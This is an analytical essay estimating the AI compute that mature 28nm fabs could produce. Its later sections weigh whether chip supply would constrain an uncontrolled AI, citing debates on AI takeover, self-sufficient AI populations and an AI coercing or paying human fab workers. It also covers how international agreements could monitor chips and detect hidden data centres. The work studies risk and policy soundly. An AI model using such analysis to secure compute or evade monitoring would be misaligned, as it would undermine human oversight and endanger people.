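Upgrading to 7nm would give a lower peak than making TPU-type chips. Each 7nm wafer replaces three to six 28nm wafers, so at a 35% die yield, 100,000 wafers of 28nm capacity could produce the equivalent of 210,000 to 420,000 H100s a month in Ascend 950 chips.

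### Memory bandwidth

Peak speed overstates what the first TPU could do, mainly because its memory was slow. It could read 34 gigabytes a second from the memory chips that held a model's weights. Its grid could do 1,350 multiply-and-add steps in the time it took to read one byte, so a program that did fewer steps with each byte left part of the grid idle.

Language models are especially prone to this problem when they generate text. For each new word or part of a word, a model typically uses each active weight once per request. With 8-bit weights, it therefore does one multiply-and-add per byte of weights. An operator can reuse the weights by processing many requests together, but would need about 1,350 at once to keep the first TPU fully busy. Larger groups can also make users wait longer.

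Jouppi and colleagues measured how much this mattered on six programs that represented 95% of Google's neural-network inference at the time. The slowest ran at 2.8 trillion operations a second and the fastest at 86 trillion. The average was 21.4 trillion, or 23% of peak.

Even that average overstates the chip's speed in typical use, because the fastest program was an image-recognition type that accounted for only a small part of Google's use. Weighting the results by the share of Google's TPU fleet that ran each type of program, and assuming that the two programs of each type were equally common, lowers the average to about 11 trillion operations a second, or 12% of peak.

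An H100 also falls short of its peak, so neither percentage can be applied directly to the H100-equivalent figures. A fairer adjustment compares how much arithmetic each chip must do per byte it reads from memory to reach its peak. The H100 can read about 3,350 gigabytes a second, so it needs roughly 300 multiply-and-add steps per byte. The TPU needs 4.5 times as many. For work limited by memory bandwidth, the TPU's peak should therefore be multiplied by 0.22, which reduces a wafer from 6.5 H100-equivalents to 1.4.

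This weakness came from Google's design, not from the 28nm process. Memory bandwidth depends largely on the memory chips and how many connections the processor has to them. Jouppi and colleagues calculated that switching to GDDR5, the graphics memory in the K80, would have given the TPU more than five times the memory bandwidth. The chip would then have needed 250 steps per byte, slightly fewer than the H100.

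According to the paper's performance model, the change would have made the TPU 3.9 times as fast on average, weighted by Google's use of each program, or 3.2 times as fast after allowing for communication with its host server. The extra memory connections would have added about 10% to the chip's area, which the designers could have recovered by shrinking an on-chip buffer. With this memory, the 28nm chip would need little or no discount relative to the H100.

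The memory, whether ordinary DRAM or the faster graphics type, would have to come from other fabs, because those making the processors could not supply it. A month's output of 100,000 wafers would yield 14.2 million chips. Giving each one 8 gibibytes, as in the first TPU, would take about 114 million gibibytes of memory a month.

Slow memory limits general-purpose chips much less. The M40 can read 288 gigabytes a second, more than eight times as much as the first TPU, but does far less arithmetic. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that 16-bit speed in Nvidia's data-centre processors doubled every 1.4 years, compared with 3.3 to 3.4 years for memory size and bandwidth. An old graphics processor is therefore closer to a modern one in memory bandwidth than in arithmetic speed.

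On long-running jobs where delays don't matter, better memory could reduce the TPU's advantage over the M40 from 15 times per wafer to about three. Google's services had time limits, and its measurements favoured the TPU more strongly. Jouppi and colleagues found that one TPU was about 15 times as fast as one K80 die when they weighted the programs by use. The K80 had to run at 37% of its maximum rate to answer one common type of request within seven milliseconds.

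Peak speed is also becoming a less reliable way to compare new chips. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that the world's capacity for inference by AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. Li's index includes memory and communication between chips, so a 28nm chip with slow memory and weak connections would look worse on that index than in H100-equivalents.

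### Packaging and communication

Packaging should cause only a small loss if the chip uses ordinary memory. The first TPU and its memory were mounted on the same circuit board, so the chip didn't need a silicon interposer or high-bandwidth memory. There is no published packaging yield for this TPU, but if 95% of working dies survived packaging, each wafer would yield 5% less compute.

The number of packages could be a bigger problem than the losses. Broadcom shipped an average of about 270,000 newer TPUs a month in the third quarter of 2026. Matching 650,000 H100-equivalents with first-generation TPUs would require more than 50 times that monthly volume.

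A 28nm chip with high-bandwidth memory would need more advanced packaging. Epoch AI's *Methodology* tracks this memory and CoWoS, TSMC's advanced packaging process, as separate inputs to AI chips. Redirecting logic wafers would not increase the supply of either.

Communication causes a larger measured loss. The first TPU could not run a complete program on its own, so a host server sent it instructions and data over a standard expansion-card connection. Communicating with the host added between 11% and 76% to the TPU's running time across the six programs. The average was 32%, which cuts the work done in a given time by about a quarter.

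This measurement covers one chip and its host, not communication among thousands of chips. Google's models had between 5 million and 100 million weights, so each fitted on one TPU. A model with a trillion 8-bit weights would need at least 117 TPUs just to store it, compared with 13 H100s. The first TPU had no direct links to other TPUs, so all traffic between them would have to pass through host servers.

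New chips could have direct links, but connecting more than a hundred of them would still be harder than connecting 13. A 25% discount is therefore probably too small for the largest models. It could be about right for smaller models that fit on one or a few chips, or for jobs that split into independent pieces.

The host servers would need chips too. Google's test server had two Intel processors for every four TPUs. At that ratio, the monthly output of 100,000 wafers would require about 7 million server processors. Intel made the processors in Google's test on its 22nm FinFET process, so even a system with 28nm TPUs relied on more advanced chips. An operator could attach more accelerators to each processor, but the accelerators might then sit idle while waiting for instructions.

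| Limit | Multiply by | H100-equivalents per wafer that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Peak speed | – | 6.5 |
| Memory bandwidth, relative to an H100 | 0.22 | 1.4 |
| Packaging losses (assumed) | 0.95 | 1.4 |
| Communication with the host server | 0.75 | 1.0 |

Redirecting 100,000 wafers a month would therefore provide about 100,000 usable H100-equivalents, or 3% of world output. Redirecting half of China's estimated capacity would provide about 460,000, or 15%. With GDDR5 memory, the memory discount would no longer apply and these figures would be 4.5 times as high.

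### Electricity

Electricity limits computing power only if a fab makes more chips than the operator can power. Jouppi and colleagues list a maximum of 75 watts for the first TPU. Matching an H100's peak speed takes about 22 of these TPUs, which together could draw 1,630 watts. Epoch AI's *AI chip production* lists the H100 at 700 watts. With the same supply of electricity, the TPUs would therefore provide 43% as much peak computing power as H100s.

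The TPU used less than its maximum power in practice. Google measured 40 watts when the chip was fully busy with an image-recognition program, plus 78 watts for its share of the host server. An operator could probably provide less power for the chip than its official rating, but would still need to power the servers.

Electricity would quickly become a problem at large scale. The chips from one month's output of 100,000 wafers could draw 1.1 gigawatts at their rated power. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its AI chips, so each month's chips would need about 2.1 gigawatts in total.

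A year's output of chips from the 28nm wafers could draw nearly 13 gigawatts before overheads. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimated in January 2026 that all the AI chips it tracked could draw over 10 gigawatts, also before overheads. Those tracked chips provided the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s, about twice the peak compute of the 28nm chips.

M40-type chips would be far less practical. Matching an H100's 16-bit peak would take about 143 of them, each drawing up to 250 watts. Together they would need nearly 36 kilowatts, 51 times as much as the H100. An operator planning to use 28nm chips on a large scale would therefore have a strong reason to choose a specialised design, even if adapting programs to it were harder.

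### Which assumption matters most

The number of wafers redirected has the largest effect on the total compute, because it could range from a small pilot to half of a country's capacity. Chip design has the second largest effect. For 100,000 wafers, switching from an M40-type chip to a TPU-type chip with GDDR5 memory raises usable output about 15-fold, from 32,000 to 460,000 H100-equivalents. Plausible changes in yield or packaging losses change the result by less than a factor of two.

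Each row below changes only one assumption from a baseline of 100,000 wafers a month of first-generation TPUs with their original memory, which gives about 100,000 usable H100-equivalents a month. The row on the size of China's capacity instead assumes that 10% of that capacity switches to AI chips.

| Assumption | Range | Usable H100-equivalents a month | High result ÷ low result |
|---|---|---|---|
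| Share of China's 22nm to 45nm capacity redirected | 1% to 50% of 900,000 wafers | 9,000 to 460,000 | 50 |
| Memory | Original DDR3 to GDDR5 | 100,000 to 460,000 | 4.5 |
| Size of China's usable capacity | 450,000 to 1.88 million wafers | 46,000 to 190,000 | 4.2 |
| Arithmetic | M40-type 32-bit to TPU-type 8-bit | 32,000 to 100,000 | 3.2 |
| Electricity | Enough for 43% of the chips to enough for all | 44,000 to 100,000 | 2.3 |
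| Yield | 50% to 90% | 64,000 to 115,000 | 1.8 |
| Communication with the host | 76% to 11% added time | 77,000 to 120,000 | 1.6 |
| Chip area | 331 to 250 square millimetres | 100,000 to 140,000 | 1.4 |
| Dies that survive packaging | 80% to 99% | 86,000 to 106,000 | 1.2 |

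## Does this capacity weaken the case that chip supply would constrain an uncontrolled AI?

Mature-node capacity only partly weakens the case. Mature fabs could probably make enough AI chips to sustain a large AI system, but people run these fabs, so the system would still depend on human workers. New chips of any kind would also matter little at first, because 100,000 redirected wafers a month would take about a decade, at best, to match the AI chips already sold. Mature capacity matters more for international limits on AI compute, because these would put most existing AI chips under supervision.

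### The argument and its critics

AI systems run on chips that eventually fail. The supply-constraint argument is that a system acting without human support would therefore need new chips, but advanced ones come from a few suppliers that are hard to replace. This argument depends on older fabs being unable to provide enough computing power instead.

In a post, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, uses this argument against the idea that an AI system could suddenly kill everyone and survive. It estimates that a graphics processor lasts five to seven years. Each step in making a replacement depends on a few companies, and much of the necessary knowledge exists only in the minds of their engineers. The post discusses only cutting-edge processors, so it does not state the assumption about older fabs.

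An AI system might learn to make chips itself, but AI Impacts argues that the system would first have to practise, and that people would notice it running a semiconductor plant far more easily than they would notice it lying about its goals. One commenter objected that the post overstates the difficulties by missing obvious partial solutions.

The blogger dnhkng argues in *Silicon Leash* that even a superintelligent AI would need human cooperation for at least a decade, because chip production relies on judgement that engineers have never managed to write down. Gwern argues in *Slowing Moore's Law* that governments could delay brain emulation, the simulation of a human brain on a computer, by regulating advanced fabs, because there are so few of them and they are so expensive.

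The main dispute is how long AI will need people. In her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation group METR describes a "self-sufficient" AI population, which could keep copying itself even if every human died. It would need to control chip production, power plants, mines and the robots to maintain them. In January 2026 she thought such a population was more likely than not to exist within ten years.

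The journalist Timothy B. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a debate with Cotra, he imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. He suggests that the rest of humanity could take decades to restart the fabs. Cotra answers that companies have a strong incentive to train AI systems on this work, and that more capable systems could learn unfamiliar tasks by trial and error.

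Cotra also points out that an AI system might take control while still relying on people for physical work. If those people kept the fabs running, chip supply would continue. The supply argument is therefore much weaker if the AI persuades, pays or coerces its human workers than if it kills them or loses their cooperation.

### Are mature fabs easier to replace?

Advanced chips depend on some of the most concentrated markets in the world. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures their concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of each supplier's percentage share. A market with one supplier scores 10,000, and US competition agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. The market for machines that print leading-edge chips scores 10,000, advanced packaging scores 8,100 and high-bandwidth memory scores 4,174.

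A 28nm AI chip with ordinary memory could avoid all three bottlenecks, and more companies could make it. Even SMIC and Hua Hong together have only about 8% of the world's mature-node chip capacity, so losing any one company would remove little of the total.

Mature fabs are less widely spread across countries than across companies. The same index, applied to the OECD's capacity data by economy, is about 2,000 to 2,300 for mature logic and 2,700 to 2,900 for logic below 20nm. Mature logic is only slightly less concentrated than advanced logic because China and Taiwan together have well over half of mature logic capacity.

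Mature fabs also share some suppliers with advanced ones, including ASML, although a working line can keep using the scanners it has. *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing* argues that expansion would remain slow even if AI did all the engineering work, partly because ASML makes only about 65 EUV scanners a year. That limit doesn't apply to 28nm fabs, which don't use EUV.

Lee's thought experiment applies to mature fabs too. They depend on technicians who know how to keep particular machines working, and on a steady supply of wafers, gases, chemicals and spare parts. Older processes should be easier to recover because more companies have experience with them. But no fab can run for long without maintenance, and most have no robots to replace their workers.

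Cotra guesses that the current AI population depends on tens of millions of people, including those who produce its electricity and materials. Switching from advanced to mature fabs would remove some specialists from that total but few of the miners, power workers and truck drivers. It might even increase the total, since less efficient chips need more electricity and equipment for the same computing power.

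Mature fabs also have other customers, and the largest Chinese foundries are nearly full. Any customers who lost their supply to an AI system would have reason to ask why. The system would also need the cooperation of a fab's managers well before it received any chips, because preparing a new AI chip usually takes one to two years.

### The chips that already exist

By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold AI chips with a combined computing power of about 20 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. Between 12 million and 16 million of these were probably in operation, depending on how long data centres took to install them. The industry is on course to produce roughly 33 million more in 2026, which would bring the total sold to about 53 million by the end of the year. Epoch AI expected the stock to grow about as fast as in 2025, when it tripled, which implies a slightly higher total.

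The table compares this total with usable output from redirected wafers, after the discounts for slow memory, packaging and communication. It also shows how long that output would take to match the 1.16 million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies held at the end of 2025, according to an Epoch AI estimate in Chip Briefing's *Visualising the AI buildout + Personal News* (2026). The estimate excludes smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese companies use abroad.

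| Redirected 12-inch wafers and chip design | Usable H100-equivalents a month | Time to match the world's 53 million | Time to match China's 1.16 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 wafers, M40-type chips | 32,000 | 138 years | 3 years |
| 100,000 wafers, first-generation TPUs | 100,000 | 44 years | 12 months |
| 100,000 wafers, TPUs with faster memory | 460,000 | 10 years | 2.5 months |
| 450,000 wafers, first-generation TPUs | 460,000 | 10 years | 2.5 months |
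| 450,000 wafers, TPUs with faster memory | 2.1 million | 2 years | 17 days |

Redirected capacity would therefore add little to the world's stock of AI compute for years, but it could greatly increase the compute available to a country or group with few advanced chips. The TPU rows apply to running finished models, not to training them.

The existing stock would also last for some time without replacements. About 60% of the 53 million H100-equivalents will have been sold in 2026, so if chips last five to seven years, most would still be working into the early 2030s. Epoch AI says the true lifetime of AI hardware is controversial, and any estimate depends on the chips having power, cooling and repairs. If the people who maintain the grid stopped working, the chips would lose electricity long before they wore out.

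An uncontrolled AI wouldn't automatically have access to this stock. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. According to its *AI data centers*, 86 sites held about 44% in September 2026. Data-centre operators can disconnect machines or cut the power, so control of data centres would matter more than control of fabs in the early stages of a conflict.

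One per cent of the existing stock of AI compute is 530,000 H100-equivalents. Producing that much compute would take more than five months at 100,000 wafers of first-generation TPUs a month. An AI system that could obtain that share of the stock would have little reason to wait for a mature-node fab to prepare a new product.

Mature fabs look more useful for maintaining a fleet of chips than for building one quickly. If chips last six years, maintaining the 1.7 million H100-equivalents that OpenAI had at the end of 2025 would mean replacing about 24,000 H100-equivalents a month. Replacing them with first-generation TPUs would take about 24,000 wafers a month, or 3% of China's estimated capacity between 20nm and 45nm. If those TPUs had faster memory, about 5,000 wafers a month would be enough.

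The assumption that older fabs couldn't supply enough computing power for an AI system of that size is therefore doubtful. The system would still need people to run the fabs, electricity, server processors and memory, and it would have to either do without new training or use a less productive chip design.

### How much compute an AI needs

No one knows how much computing power a dangerous AI system would need. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* treats this as central to whether an improvised chip supply chain would be good enough, since that depends on how many chips an AI needs and what kind. A system that could run on a few hundred advanced chips would have little need for new fabs, while one that needed tens of millions could not get them from mature fabs for many years.

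The compute needed to train an AI to a given level of ability also falls over time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the reduction at a factor of three each year, based on a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues. At that rate, reaching the same level would take one-ninth as much compute after two years and less than one-eightieth after four.

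Progress can be uneven. The transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models, cut the compute requirement by a factor of 7.2 on its own, equal to nearly two years of average progress. The estimates cover only training, so they don't show that the compute needed to run a model falls at the same rate.

Old fabs might be able to make enough chips to train a model like DeepSeek-R1, a leading Chinese model of early 2025, which Scher and colleagues estimate took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. If a fab used 9,000 wafers, or 1% of China's estimated monthly capacity between 20nm and 45nm, to make M40-type chips, which can train models, it would produce about 567,000 of them. If they averaged 10% of their peak speed, these chips could perform 4 × 10²⁴ operations in about four months.

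The assumed 10% may be too high, because it would require more than half a million old-style processors to work together on one training run. They could also draw about 140 megawatts before overheads. Still, the calculation suggests that mature fabs could supply enough compute to train a model near the frontier of early 2025. It doesn't show that they could supply enough to train one at the 2026 frontier, because the compute used to train the leading models has been growing four- to fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI.

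Better algorithms make chips from mature fabs more useful, but they do the same for every advanced chip already installed. As compute requirements fall, an uncontrolled AI would be more likely to find enough in existing data centres and less likely to need new production. Mature capacity makes the most difference if an AI needs a moderate amount of compute and can't access existing chips.

### Mature fabs in proposed international agreements

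International limits on AI could create those conditions for a state by supervising existing chips and restricting new ones. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have drafted such an agreement. The United States and China would lead a coalition that prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ operations, registers existing AI chips and monitors the production of new ones.

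The draft defines "advanced computer chips" as those made on processes at least as advanced as 28nm and treats AI chips as a subset of them. This excludes processes at 40nm and above. The notes on the draft's definitions don't explain the choice of 28nm.

The draft applies monitoring to plants "producing or potentially producing AI chips" and leaves the precise definition to a later annex, so it wouldn't necessarily put every 28nm fab under inspection. A 28nm line with a general-purpose logic process could reasonably count as a potential producer, while one set up only for display drivers might not.

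Coalition members could freely trade ordinary 28nm chips and the tools to make them, but sales to countries outside the coalition would need authorisation. The agreement would therefore do little to slow China's mature-node expansion if China joined. If China stayed out, the restrictions would go well beyond current American export controls.

Scher and colleagues expect monitoring to be feasible because so few companies make advanced AI chips. They suggest starting with logic chips, high-bandwidth memory, packaging and EUV scanners. Including mature fabs would make the task larger, because the OECD counts about five times as many fabs that can make mature logic as advanced logic. Many of the mature fabs use processes coarser than 28nm, so inspectors would need to visit only some of them, but the public data don't show how many.

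Other proposals concentrate on the most advanced production:

- *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) recommends watching for new advanced AI chip plants and controlling inputs such as EUV machines and silicon wafers. The controls on wafers could affect mature fabs too.
- *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes fab inspections to check for unauthorised production and confirm that each plant has the capacity its owner claims. The same checks could work at a 28nm fab.
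- *Keep the Future Human* (2023) would begin with the United States, China and other countries that host advanced chip manufacturing. Countries with only mature fabs could join later.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) focuses on how states use chips rather than where they make them. Its proposals, from security features inside chips to whistleblower programmes, cover projects that use thousands of high-end AI chips for several months. One goal is to confirm that nobody has a hidden AI data centre. The paper's summary sets no process-node limit, but a project built from 28nm chips could need far more chips to reach the same computing power.

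A limit on total computing power is therefore more reliable than one on the number of chips or the process used to make them. The MIRI draft takes this approach by requiring supervision of any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents of speed or memory. About 150 chips with as much memory as Google's first TPU would exceed the memory limit.

Large clusters of 28nm chips would also be harder to hide, because they would need more power, equipment and construction to reach the same speed. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate data centres as small as 10,000 H100-equivalents. The H100s in such a site would draw up to 7 megawatts. Matching their peak speed would take about 217,000 first-generation TPUs, which would draw 16 megawatts.

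Mature fabs matter most for how quickly a country could rebuild its AI capacity after leaving an agreement. Scher and colleagues suggest that if governments decommissioned existing AI chips and their supply chain, rebuilding might take a decade or more. That estimate looks too long for a country that kept its 28nm logic fabs, which could probably begin producing AI chips within one to two years. The agreement they propose, however, would leave existing AI chips in place, so a country that withdrew could use those much sooner.

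Algorithmic progress would weaken all of these limits. If the compute needed for training fell by a factor of three each year, the 16-H100 threshold would have to drop to about five H100s after one year and to less than one after three to keep the same level of control. Inspectors would then have to track ordinary computers as well as data centres. The MIRI draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient AI methods, which is much more intrusive than monitoring fabs.
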